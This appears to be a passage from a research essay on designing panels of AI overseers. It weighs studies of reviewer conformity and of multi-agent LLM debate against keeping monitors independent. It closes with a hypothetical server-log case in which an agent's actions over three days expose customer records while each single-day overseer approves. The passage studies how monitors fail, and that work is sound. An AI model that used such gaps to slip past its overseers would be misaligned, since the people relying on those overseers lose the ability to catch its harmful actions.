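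### Fifty thousand claims about drugs and genes

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined 51,292 published claims that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene. They compared these claims, drawn from 3,363 articles, with an automated experiment that had exposed cells to thousands of compounds and recorded how the cells' genes responded. They counted a claim as replicated if the experiment found an effect in the same direction.

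Chance alone would produce a match about half the time. The claims matched in 55.6% of cases, and in 60.4% of the 21,181 cases where the experiment's result held up across different cells, doses and durations. Danchev and colleagues used only these cases in the rest of their analysis. The experiment has errors of its own, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a paper was wrong. But nobody had filtered its results to fit what a field already believed, so there is no obvious reason for its errors to favour one kind of research community over another.

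The published papers agreed with one another much more than they agreed with the experiment. Pairs of papers on the same claim pointed in the same direction 98.9% of the time when they shared an author and 88.9% of the time when they did not. Claims from overlapping teams matched the experiment less often, which suggests that these teams did not agree more because they were more often right.

Danchev and colleagues took 2,493 claims that were each backed by several papers and measured how much the papers' authors overlapped. For two papers, the overlap is the number of shared authors divided by the total number of different authors. Two papers with five authors each, two of them in common, have an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. A claim's social independence is 1 minus the average overlap across all pairs of its papers. The study also measured centralisation, using the Gini coefficient of the number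 of papers each author had written about the claim. Economists use this coefficient to measure income inequality. Here it is 0 if everyone wrote the same number of papers and rises when a few people appear on most of them.

The odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for the most socially independent claims as for the least, and 0.36 times as high for the most centralised claims as for the least. Multiplying the odds by 0.36 would lower a 75% chance of replication (odds of 3 to 1) to 52%. Using different methods and citing different earlier work also predicted replication. When all the measures went into one model, though, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the others' predictive power. Teams with no authors in common also tend to use different methods, so it is hard to tell from these data whether separate authorship or different methods matters more.

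Widely supported claims still replicated more often. Those with about seven confirming papers replicated 45.5% more often than chance would predict, compared with 19% for claims that mostly rested on a single paper. But when a centralised group had produced all the support, a widely supported claim was about as likely to replicate as one reported in a single paper. Similarly, the votes of Kohli's nine judges counted for far fewer than nine independent votes because the judges made the same errors.

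A follow-up, *Detecting signal from science* (Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2020), applied the same approach to claims that software had extracted from the literature about how genes affect one another. It found that claims were most likely to replicate when the groups behind them shared a scientific focus but were socially and institutionally independent. The follow-up tested claims against the same automated experiment as the first study and shares two authors with it, so by its own standard it is not a fully independent confirmation.

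### Did independence cause the better results?

The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that independent teams make findings more robust. In his blog post *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, he suggested that outside laboratories may be more interested in repeating results that apply widely. If so, independent teams would be drawn to results that were already sound, and encouraging them to study other claims would not make those claims sounder.

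Evans replied that outside laboratories could hardly know which claims were right before they began. He thought it much more likely that laboratories close to the original finding hold back results that contradict it. Danchev added that if outsiders were merely avoiding unreliable claims, insiders' papers about those claims should conflict, but they almost never did. Danchev also accepted that the findings show an association, not a cause.

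These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. An effect that occurs in only one type of cell will appear every time a laboratory repeats its experiment on those cells, so the insiders can agree honestly and still fail to match an experiment on many types. Restricting the analysis to effects that held up across conditions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study's own figures also show a sign of selection. The first papers about claims that later won wide support matched the experiment 72% of the time, compared with 60.1% for claims with little support, nearly all of which appeared in only one paper. The later papers can't have made the first ones more accurate, so the claims that attracted them must already have been better on average. This shows that scientists tend to follow up the sounder claims, although the comparison is based on how many papers a claim attracted,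 not how independent they were.

Even if independence did cause the better results, it doesn't require separation, since a laboratory that tests a published claim has usually read the original paper. The more reliable claims were those that different people had tested in their own experiments, perhaps with different methods. This is a reason for panel designers to choose overseers that differ and let each gather its own evidence, but it is much weaker evidence on whether overseers should read one another's reasoning while they work.

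One exploratory result bears more directly on that question. When researchers from the original paper also took part in its early confirmation, the community that formed around the claim was much more centralised than when an independent team confirmed it (a Gini coefficient of 0.62 against 0.40). Danchev and colleagues suspect that such claims receive less attention from outsiders. If so, early agreement within one group may discourage people who would have tested the claim differently, much as an early report about storage might have sent all the overseers of the login service in the same direction.

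### Scores from reviewers who did not exist

Review panels resemble panels of overseers more closely, because several people assess the same item and give it a score. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, tested how much such reviewers influence one another. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 short research proposals. After giving an overall score from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", that supposedly came from other, anonymous reviewers. The researchers had made these scores up, and always placed them entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own. A control group saw only their own scores again. (The organisers based the real awards on the first scores, so the deception cost no applicant any money.)

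Reviewers who saw the invented scores changed their own in 47.1% of reviews. The control group made no changes in 30 reviews. All but one of the changes went towards the invented scores, and most were by a single point. Even so, in a calculation with six winning proposals, only two would have remained winners under the revised scores.

This was pure conformity, since the reviewers received no reasons and the scores contained no information. It was still reasonable for a reviewer who believed that several colleagues had scored a proposal lower to move towards them, and Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that someone aiming for accuracy should nearly always do so. The experiment shows how readily experts respond to scores given without reasons, but not whether real scores would have made them more or less accurate.

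Women were about 13 percentage points more likely than men to revise their scores, and the most highly cited tenth of reviewers were about 24 points less likely than the rest. Anonymity didn't prevent these differences, because they came from reviewers' own readiness to revise, not from how they saw their colleagues. The reviewers who revised less didn't seem to be better reviewers, at least by the available measure, which was how close their first scores came to the average of their colleagues' scores. Similarly, if one model on a panel of different AI models rarely changes its verdict and the others often do, discussion will increase that model's influence whether or not it is the most accurate.

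### Do low scores pull harder?

Reviewers lowered very high scores 64% of the time after seeing lower ones, but raised very low scores only 24% of the time after seeing higher ones. This gap may not reflect a strong bias towards criticism, because the two groups of reviewers may have differed in other ways. Those who had given a very high score could only see lower ones, and those who had given a very low score could only see higher ones. In the middle of the scale, where chance decided whether a reviewer saw lower or higher scores, the rates of revision were almost equal, at 50.0% and 47.9%.

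Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, combined that competition with a second one, in which 92 reviewers assessed 50 proposals, each for up to $50,000, about microbes in the human body. Across both competitions, reviewers lowered their scores by 0.76 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.45 after seeing higher ones, relative to reviewers who saw scores similar to their own. For scores in the middle of the scale, the figures were 0.63 and 0.56. That gap is smaller than the margin of error, although it grew to 0.91 against 0.51 when Lane and colleagues compared each reviewer's assessments only with that reviewer's other assessments. Lower scores probably do influence reviewers somewhat more than higher ones, but much of the overall difference comes from the ends of the scale.

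Lane and colleagues worry that giving criticism extra weight would favour safe proposals over ambitious ones. In oversight, the same bias might be welcome because it would make a lone objector less likely to give way to two approvals, which was the danger in the login case. It would also cause more false alarms.

The second competition also asked reviewers to explain their decisions. One reviewer, who had given a proposal 5 out of 9, lowered the score to 3 after seeing invented scores of 1 to 3, and explained that the applicants had not said how they would control for a factor that affects gut microbes. About 85% of the comments from reviewers who had seen lower scores dealt with the merits of the proposal, such as its impact or design, compared with about 62% from those who had seen scores like their own.

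So reviewers saw a verdict with no evidence behind it, looked for evidence, and found some. The weakness may well have been real, in which case the proposal received a more thorough review. But reviewers who saw low scores looked mainly for faults. Anyone who later read the explanation would find a specific, relevant criticism and no mention of the invented score that had prompted it. An overseer's revised reasoning could mislead an engineer in the same way. Three reports with three different reasons to approve look like independent support, even if two of the overseers found their reasons only after reading the first one's verdict.

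### Who speaks first

Reviewers can argue in a real discussion, but whoever speaks first may set its direction. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference, in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. The conference's reviewers wrote their reviews alone, read one another's reviews and the authors' reply, and then discussed the paper online.

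The trial covered 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. For about half of them, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to join in. For the rest, they reversed the order. Not every reviewer complied, but enough did to make the two groups differ. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened the discussion had given an average initial score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

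The conference accepted 21% of the papers whose discussion a favourable reviewer was asked to open and 25% of the others. If the first speaker had swayed the rest, the first group should have had the higher rate. Chance could easily explain the difference. The margin of error runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher for the first group, so any effect in the expected direction would be very small.

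This is reassuring about the order of speaking, but not about discussion itself. The spread of scores shrank by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score across all papers hardly changed. The reviewers who opened the discussion also moved towards the others. As in Zurich, opinions moved closer to their initial average.

Stelmakh and colleagues cite earlier laboratory groups in which the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than its members' private opinions did. In those groups, however, people chose when to speak, so the first speaker may have been the most forceful. The ICML reviewers had also committed to their views in writing before the discussion, and they could read every review no matter who spoke first. Either of these could have protected them from the first speaker's influence, which would support collecting separate verdicts before a discussion.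 The trial didn't include a group that skipped this step, so it can't confirm the explanation. The discussions were also short, at just over four messages per paper.

### Agreement within a panel and between panels

Suppose three reviewers discuss a proposal until they all give it the same score. The evidence may have convinced them, two may have given way to the third, or they may have compromised on a middle score. The scores match in each case, so they don't show which of these happened.

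Having a second panel assess the same proposals separately can help show whether discussion improves judgement. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites a reliability of about 0.23 for single reviewers of medical research, which is roughly the correlation to expect between two people's scores for the same proposals. If two panels each average three separate scores, a standard formula puts the correlation between the panels at (3 × 0.23)/(1 + 2 × 0.23), or 0.47. If discussion only brings each panel's members to their average score, the correlation stays at 0.47. If each panel instead adopts the view of one random member, the correlation drops to 0.23, even though everyone within each panel agrees. If discussion leads both panels to the truth, the correlation approaches 1. Discussion that improves judgement should therefore make separate panels agree more.

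In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) ran this test with 42 experienced reviewers for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research in the United States. They formed four panels that worked much like real ones and gave them a pool of 25 real applications. In each panel, three reviewers wrote critiques and gave first scores from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed only the half with the best first scores. The table shows agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

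| Scores compared | Within panels | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| First scores, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| First scores, discussed applications only | −0.224 | −0.012 |
| Final scores of the three assigned reviewers | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Final scores of the whole panel | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Agreement within panels rose greatly. The rules explain part of the last figure, because the other panel members had often not reviewed the application and were expected to stay within the range set by the three assigned reviewers. But agreement among the assigned reviewers also rose, from worse than chance to fairly good.

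In the study by Pier and colleagues, discussion seems to have produced a great deal of agreement inside panels but no clear improvement between them. Their own conclusion, that different panels agreed less after discussion than before, is probably too strong. Agreement between panels fell from 0.231 to −0.052, but the first figure covers all the applications and the second only the discussed ones. For the discussed ones alone, agreement was close to zero both before and after discussion. The researchers also found that, for 12 applications, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points. But panels didn't discuss applications they had initially scored poorly, so those poor scores were left out of the comparison, which made the initial scores look closer together than they were.

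One application, called Molloy in the study, shows how this can happen. Two panels each began with an average score of 3.0. In one, all three reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious concerns. One reviewer changed to 5, and the other two immediately did the same. The chair had questioned what a 4 should mean, but nobody had raised a new fact about the application in that exchange. The other panel ended at 3.

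Talk of this kind was common, and panels whose members challenged one another's scores more often also revised their scores more often, although four panels provide only weak evidence. This suggests that some of the disagreement between panels was about the scale rather than the science. Overseers that rate code from 1 to 5 would have more room to drift apart in this way than overseers that answer a more definite question, such as whether a dismissed employee can still log in.

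Other studies that compared separate groups had similar results. Pier and colleagues describe a trial in which Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels and had both evaluate the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Discussion did not make the evaluations more reliable. Hofer and colleagues (2000) studied reviewers who judged the quality of medical care, which is closer to oversight because the work under review was already finished. Stelmakh and colleagues report that, in this study, discussion in pairs increased agreement within each pair but not between members of different pairs.

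*TASTE*, in which researchers compared safety proposals, is a partial exception because discussion seemed to help them recognise which of their own judgements deserved confidence. Average scores would not show this benefit.

### How much did the reviewers disagree to begin with?

Low agreement before discussion is also a problem for the case for separation. If reviewers working separately disagree about almost everything, their disagreement doesn't show which proposals need a closer look. A later paper from the same project, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

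That conclusion may not extend to ordinary pools of applications. All the applications in the study were good enough to win funding, either at once or after revision, and it is harder to agree on the order of similar things. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee demonstrated this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 applications to another programme, each scored by three reviewers who never met. The reliability of a single reviewer was about 0.4 across all 72 applications, but much lower, and sometimes zero, among the best-rated ones. Reviewers can apparently tell strong proposals from weak ones but can't reliably rank the strong ones.

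Reviewers can also largely agree before they discuss a proposal. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large European funding scheme, found that reviewers' separate assessments mostly agreed with one another and were close to the scores they reached together. It remains unclear why agreement differs between schemes. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test whether agreement depended on factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and found that most of the effects were small.

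### Panels without an answer key

Separate panels can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a bias, as the AI reviewers did when better wording raised their scores. Checking whether they are right requires a measure of the right answer that doesn't come from reviewers. Danchev and colleagues had such a measure in the automated experiment, but the studies of grant panels and conference papers lacked one. Teplitskiy and colleagues, for instance, judged a review's quality by its distance from the other reviewers' average, which counts a lone reviewer who spots a real flaw as a poor one.

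Later results are an alternative, but they exist only for projects that went ahead. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* could track citations for only the 227 successful applications out of 2,063, and nobody can know how many citations the other 1,836 would have received with funding. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that reviewers' scores were a poor guide to the output of funded projects. Poor prediction might mean that the reviewers judged badly, or that the output of good projects depends heavily on luck.

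In a survey by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, reviewers said that discussion clarified differences of opinion and informed members who had not been assigned the proposal. They may be right, but people who have just reached agreement would probably think discussion had helped whether or not it had moved them closer to the truth.

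Many of the things that AI overseers check have an answer key. People later confirmed every bug in the 1,000 code changes that Yang and colleagues used, and medicine has similar material in scans that a second doctor read without seeing the first doctor's opinion. An experimenter can use these cases to record each overseer's verdict before and after it reads the others, then count how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

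## What happens when AI overseers read each other

Researchers have run this kind of before-and-after count on language models, mostly with exam questions rather than code changes. The procedure is a discussion with no assigned sides and no judge, although researchers usually call it "multi-agent debate".

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used the standard version:

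1. Each model answers a question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each model then reads the others' answers and reasoning, with an instruction to treat them as advice, and gives an updated answer.
3. The models do this once more.
4. The majority answer after the last round becomes the group's answer.

Wynn and colleagues formed every possible group of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested each group on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The majority vote after discussion was less accurate than a vote on the models' first answers in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and subject, including all ten on common sense. The largest fall was from 40% to 28%, on general knowledge, for a group of one Llama and two Mistrals. Many of the other falls were within the margin of error, and for groups of three GPT-4o-minis, the strongest of the models, accuracy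 changed by less than one percentage point in every subject.

Models switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other member of the group shared it, which is the position of the lone objector in the login case. Telling the models that they would earn points only for correct answers did not significantly reduce these switches.

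This looks like conformity, but the experiment can't prove it. The models received the others' answers and arguments together, so a model that switched answers may have found an argument convincing. It may also have switched because someone asked it to think again.

### Conformity, persuasion and second thoughts

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these three causes in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and disagreed on about a fifth of them. For nearly all of the questions they disagreed on, each copy then reconsidered its first answer under three separate conditions: seeing nothing from the other copies, seeing their answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each of these questions.

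| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a request to reconsider | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing the others' reasoning as well | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In 37% of cases, the model changed its answer without any contact, so counting every change after a discussion as conformity would greatly overestimate it. The second row shows conformity in the strict sense. In 29% of the cases where a model had kept its answer when reconsidering alone, it adopted another copy's answer without seeing any reasons for it. The third row shows persuasion, which led to wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though chance could explain the difference.

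Raw counts can mislead because a model with a wrong answer can only be corrected if another copy has the right one. Hao and colleagues therefore counted wrong answers only where at least one other copy was right, and adjusted for how many copies had shared the model's first answer. After seeing only the other copies' answers, models corrected 33% of their wrong answers and gave up 24% of their right ones. When they also saw the reasoning, they corrected 40% and gave up 32%. Seeing the reasoning therefore made models more likely to change their answers, by about the same amount whether they had started out right or wrong.

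Reading one another's reasoning made the group no more accurate than reconsidering alone. A vote on the copies' first answers was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions. That rose to 77.35% both when the copies reconsidered alone and when they read one another's reasoning, although reading meant processing 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading corrected the majority on 107 questions and misled it on another 107.

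A model's accuracy depends heavily on how many of the other answers it sees are correct. In a further test, Hao and colleagues chose the four answers that a model saw. The model ended up right 5.6% of the time when none of the four was correct, 14% when only one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were.

A wrong answer could also do more harm when it comes with a bad argument. Hao and colleagues took 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed the model one wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it 64% of the time when it came without reasons and 87% when it came with a plausible but false explanation. Two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, adopted the bare answer much less often (20% and 23%), but the explanation raised those rates to 37% and 54%. Because the cases were ones where GPT-4o was weak, the lower rates don't show that the newer models are generally harder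 to mislead.

Hao and colleagues found that telling models to stay independent of each other raised accuracy by about 15 points in high-risk cases they had picked using the answer key. When they picked cases without the key, as a designer would have to, the instruction kept models from adopting each other's corrections as well as each other's mistakes, and it did not measurably improve accuracy.

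### The same evidence from a more important source

Another way to identify conformity is to keep the evidence fixed and change who presents it. If a model accepts a weak argument from a "senior expert" after rejecting the same argument from a junior colleague, the argument can't explain the difference. Das and Roy (2026) ran this test in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* with open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. The table shows how often a model moved towards the evidence it received.

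| Evidence | Low-status source | Medium-status source | High-status source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and correct | 80% | 84% | 87% |
| Weak and correct | 55% | 65% | 73% |
| Weak and incorrect | 16% | 27% | 42% |
| Strong and incorrect | 8% | 13% | 22% |

The models responded to quality, since they accepted correct evidence from a low-status source more often than incorrect evidence from a high-status one. But status helped incorrect evidence most. Moving from a low-status to a high-status source multiplied the odds of acceptance by 3.8 for weak incorrect evidence and by 2.2 for weak correct evidence. Giving extra weight to high-status sources therefore makes a model a little worse at telling good evidence from bad.

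It may still be sensible to defer to a source that is usually right, as it was for the grant reviewers who moved towards their supposed colleagues' scores. Das and Roy tested this with panels of four models. They measured how accurate each model was alone, then decided how much influence it would have during three rounds of discussion. The next table shows the change in the panel's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same models before discussion. The last column shows how much of the panel's original disagreement remained, averaged over the tests.

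| Who has influence | School maths | MMLU-Pro | Expert science | Common misconceptions | Simulated household tasks | Disagreement left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.8 | 35% |
| The most accurate models | +3.5 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +1.9 | +3.9 | 42% |
| Models chosen without regard to accuracy | −1.1 | −1.9 | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 | 28% |
| The least accurate models | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −1.8 | 15% |

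These figures support the second premise of the case for separation, that reading each other's reasoning removes disagreement between overseers even when it doesn't correct their errors. Panels whose members had equal influence lost about two thirds of their disagreement, while their accuracy changed by two points at most. Panels led by their least accurate members lost 85% of their disagreement and became less accurate, so an engineer who took growing agreement as a sign of success would have trusted the worst panels most.

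The order of the last three rows stayed the same when Das and Roy varied the panel size from two to sixteen models. Small differences in the table are not very reliable, though. The expert science test, GPQA, has only a few hundred questions, so one answer changes the score by about 0.2 points, yet the reported margins of error are often no wider than that.

Das and Roy also measured only how much disagreement disappeared, not how often a correct minority gave way. The closest they come is one school maths problem that three of four models solved correctly. The fourth, a weaker but influential model, insisted that a remainder was 14 rather than 12. One of the three accepted this and changed its answer from 122 to 124, leaving the panel split two against two. (Even this case is unclear, because the text treats 122 as the right answer and the accompanying table lists 124.)

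Their remedy, which they describe only in general terms, is a rule that holds back a change of answer when the evidence doesn't support the influential source. Averaged over the five tests, panels led by their least accurate members lost 2.9 points through discussion, while panels with the rule gained 0.2. Qiu and Gill found a similar result when they required disputes about code to be grounded in the code.

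However, the rule mostly undid damage. It returned panels to roughly the accuracy they had before their members read each other's reasoning, and keeping the members apart would have preserved that accuracy without a rule. The substantial gains came from giving the most accurate models more influence, which a designer can do only after testing the models on past cases. With those results, the designer could also keep the overseers apart and give the better ones' votes more weight.

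### Judges that score together

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of panels of overseers, because its models assessed writing instead of answering exam questions. Six models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5, with human scores as the standard. In the main arrangement, one copy of a model was told to be strict and another to be lenient. The two copies scored each text separately, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own four times. The panel's result was the average of their final scores.

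The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between a judge's score and the human score, averaged over the six models.

| Arrangement | Error on essays | Error on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.644 | 0.682 |
| Two neutral judges in discussion | 0.733 | 0.687 |
| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.884 |
| A strict and a lenient judge in discussion | 0.935 | 0.813 |
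| The same pair with scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.994 |

The strict and lenient pair did much worse than a single judge, but Song and colleagues blame the strict instructions more than the discussion. A strict judge alone did even worse, and two neutral judges did about as well as one on summaries and somewhat worse on essays. But the neutral pair is a weak test of discussion. Both judges were the same model with the same instructions and almost no randomness in their output, so each judge's reasoning gave the other little new information.

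Discussion itself did some harm. Working alone on the essays, strict judges scored 0.75 points below the human average and lenient ones 0.09 above it. Averaging their scores would have put a pair 0.33 below it. After discussion, the pairs were 0.59 below, so the lenient judges had moved further than the strict ones. Grant reviewers may also tend to give low scores extra weight.

An engineer could not have judged the overseers' accuracy here from how closely they agreed. On the essays, the two copies of Qwen3.5-27B ended only 0.002 points apart on average, but their typical error was 1.28 points, compared with 0.94 for the same model judging alone. The two copies of Gemma3-27B ended 0.09 points apart, and their typical error was 0.53, the same as when that model judged alone.

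Song and colleagues also tested whether seeing each other's scores made the judges agree more closely, by letting them read each other's reasons with the scores hidden. The final gap between the judges roughly doubled on essays and nearly tripled on summaries, so the scores had brought them closer together. But the error also grew, which counts against the idea that a panel should share its reasoning and hide only its verdicts. The result isn't evidence against keeping judges separate, because these judges still read each other's arguments. Hiding the scores also meant blanking out every number in those arguments, which may have made some of them harder to follow.

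### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

The judges that favoured low scores show that a bias can survive discussion. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) uses a model from physics to explain how discussion can also make a bias much stronger in some conditions.

Suppose a group chooses between two answers, and let m be the share choosing the first minus the share choosing the second. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an even split. In a large group of identical models, the value in the next round is

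tanh((c × m + b) / T)

Here c is how strongly the models follow one another, b is their own bias, and T is how random their answers are. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. A small bias stays fairly small if c/T is below 1, but each round amplifies it if c/T is above 1.

With a slight bias (b/T = 0.1), 55% of the models choose the first answer when they work alone. If c/T is 0.5, discussion raises this share to about 60%, where it stays. If c/T is 2, the share climbs from 55% to 65%, 80%, 93% and then 97% by the fifth round. In both cases, the models learn nothing new about the question.

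Okawa tested this on choices with no right answer, such as picking one of two symbols. Each model saw only the others' choices. Groups behaved much as the formula predicts, except that the change from weak to strong amplification was more gradual because the groups were small. In a more realistic test, copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. At low randomness, the copies came to favour their own model's answers within one or two rounds, and they agreed less with human judges. Mixing different models weakened this biased consensus, as did mixing copies with different amounts of randomness.

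Discussion can create false unanimity without any bias. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models discussion among agents that treat each answer they read as evidence and update by Bayes's rule. In this model, the agents' average accuracy is a martingale, meaning that another round of discussion is not expected to change it. Some agents correct themselves and others switch to wrong answers, and on average these changes cancel out.

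If five overseers err independently and are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote before discussion is right 68% of the time, and all five are wrong together only 1% of the time. If they instead talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy stays at 60%, they will be unanimously right 60% of the time and unanimously wrong 40% of the time. The panel is then less accurate, and there is no dissenting vote to flag its mistakes. Real overseers are more alike than this to begin with, so they would lose less by talking.

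According to Das and Roy, Choi and colleagues also found in experiments that voting alone explains much of the improvement usually credited to discussion. In other words, a group often beats a single model because it can combine several answers, which it could do without any contact between the models.

### Why some studies find that discussion helps

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their judges first answer separately, then read the whole discussion before each new round, and stop once they all agree or their pattern of accuracy stabilises. Hu and colleagues report significantly more accurate judgements than majority voting across a range of tasks and models, and offer a proof of why this should happen.

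The proof assumes that each task has one correct reading and several mistaken ones. After reading the other responses, a judge favours whichever reading makes those responses most probable. At least one judge must start from the correct reading, and the others can then learn from it.

By the proof's own formula, though, one such judge may not be enough. Suppose that four of five responses come from the same mistaken reading and one from the correct reading, and that each is twice as probable under the reading that produced it as under the other. Together they multiply the odds on the correct reading by 2/2⁴, or 1/8, so the judges move toward the mistaken reading. But if the correct response is so convincing that it is 100 times as probable under the correct reading, it outweighs the other four, and the odds rise by a factor of 100/16, or about 6.

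The theories disagree about how easily a good argument is recognised. In the model of Choi and colleagues, discussion moves judges towards a right answer no more than towards a wrong one, while Hu and colleagues assume that it favours the right answer. GPT-4o's results on exam questions are closer to the first theory, since one right answer among four seldom prevailed. A test showing that a dismissed employee can still log in would be much closer to the second. The judges in CodeVisionary did better with discussion than without it, and they could see the results of running the code.

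The proof also assumes that judges who interpret a task the same way respond independently. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold if judges copy one another or share strong biases. Kohli's nine judges shared many of their errors before any contact with one another.

Studies also differ in what they compare discussion with.

| Study | Task | Compared with | Effect of discussion |
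|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Judging answers | A vote without discussion | Better |
| Wynn and colleagues | Exam questions | A vote without discussion | Worse in 21 of 30 cases |
| Hao and colleagues | Exam questions | A vote after reconsidering alone | No difference |
| Song and colleagues | Scoring essays and summaries | One judge | No better on average, and worse with a strict judge |

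Comparing discussion with a vote on first answers doesn't separate the effect of discussion from any benefit of thinking again. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two different models exchanged comments once, and both were more accurate than when they answered alone in 19 of 21 settings, by about 7% on average. Both beat the same models reconsidering alone in only 9 of the 21. The gain reported by Hu and colleagues may therefore come partly from reconsidering. But a benefit from reconsidering can't explain why most of the groups studied by Wynn and colleagues did worse after discussion than with a vote on their first answers. Those groups mostly contained weak models, which probably explains part of the difference between the two results.

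A panel of judges can also compare well with a vote but poorly with its best member. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges, and its best voting panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06%. Every panel that held a discussion did 0.69% to 3.29% worse than its strongest member had done alone. Results vary by task. In one set of experiments in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), groups of seven scored up to 1.8 points higher than a single model on a general-knowledge exam, but groups of every size scored about three points lower on questions about legal contracts.

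### Do these results hold for the models of late 2026?

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small, old or both. Wynn and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Song and colleagues tested open-weight judges with at most 27 billion, and Okawa used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. Hao and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. None of these experiments used a frontier model of late 2026, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to one.

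Some evidence suggests that better models benefit more from discussion. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, the strongest model's performance barely dropped when it talked to copies of itself. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two largest open-weight judges that Song and colleagues tested, made smaller errors on both essays and summaries after a neutral discussion than it did alone. Being able to run code or look up a source should also help a model reject a confident mistake.

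But newer models don't always resist a majority much better. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus, which came out more than a year later, in about 14,000 cases where a three-to-one majority favored a wrong answer. Qwen3-Plus was only 2 percentage points less likely to give up a right answer. Models also differ greatly in how often they change their answers without any pressure. On MMLU-Pro questions that had split their groups, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. If an overseer changes its answers that often on its own, a designer who only compares its verdicts before and after a discussion will learn very little about the discussion's effect.

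## What debate and pooled evidence add

The models in those experiments all read the same exam question, so one could help another only by reasoning better. Overseers reviewing a long log may each know something the others don't. If they share what they know, they can find faults that no vote would reveal, which is the best reason to let them read one another's reasoning.

### A fault that no overseer can see alone

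Suppose an AI agent runs a company's servers, and three overseers each check one day of its log.

- On Monday, the agent turns off a job that empties a shared folder every night, because the job slows down the server. The folder holds only temporary files, so Monday's overseer approves.
- On Tuesday, the agent copies customer records into the folder to test a new report. Company rules allow this because a nightly job empties the folder, so Tuesday's overseer approves.
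- On Wednesday, the agent lets an outside designer into the folder to collect some images. Designers often get access to temporary files, so Wednesday's overseer approves.

The customer records are still in the folder on Wednesday, and the designer can read them. Each overseer has judged its own day sensibly, and the engineer receives three approvals. Assigning two overseers to each day would only produce six approvals. Asking the overseers how confident they are wouldn't help either, because if each sees a 1% risk, the average is also 1%. Most of the mistakes Kohli's panel made drew dissenting votes, but every judge on that panel had read the whole question.

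A designer could give all three overseers the whole log and still keep them from reading each other's reasoning. If the log is too long for that, the overseers have to report the facts they find, and someone has to combine them. Monday's overseer would have to report a change that it considered harmless.

### What groups leave unsaid

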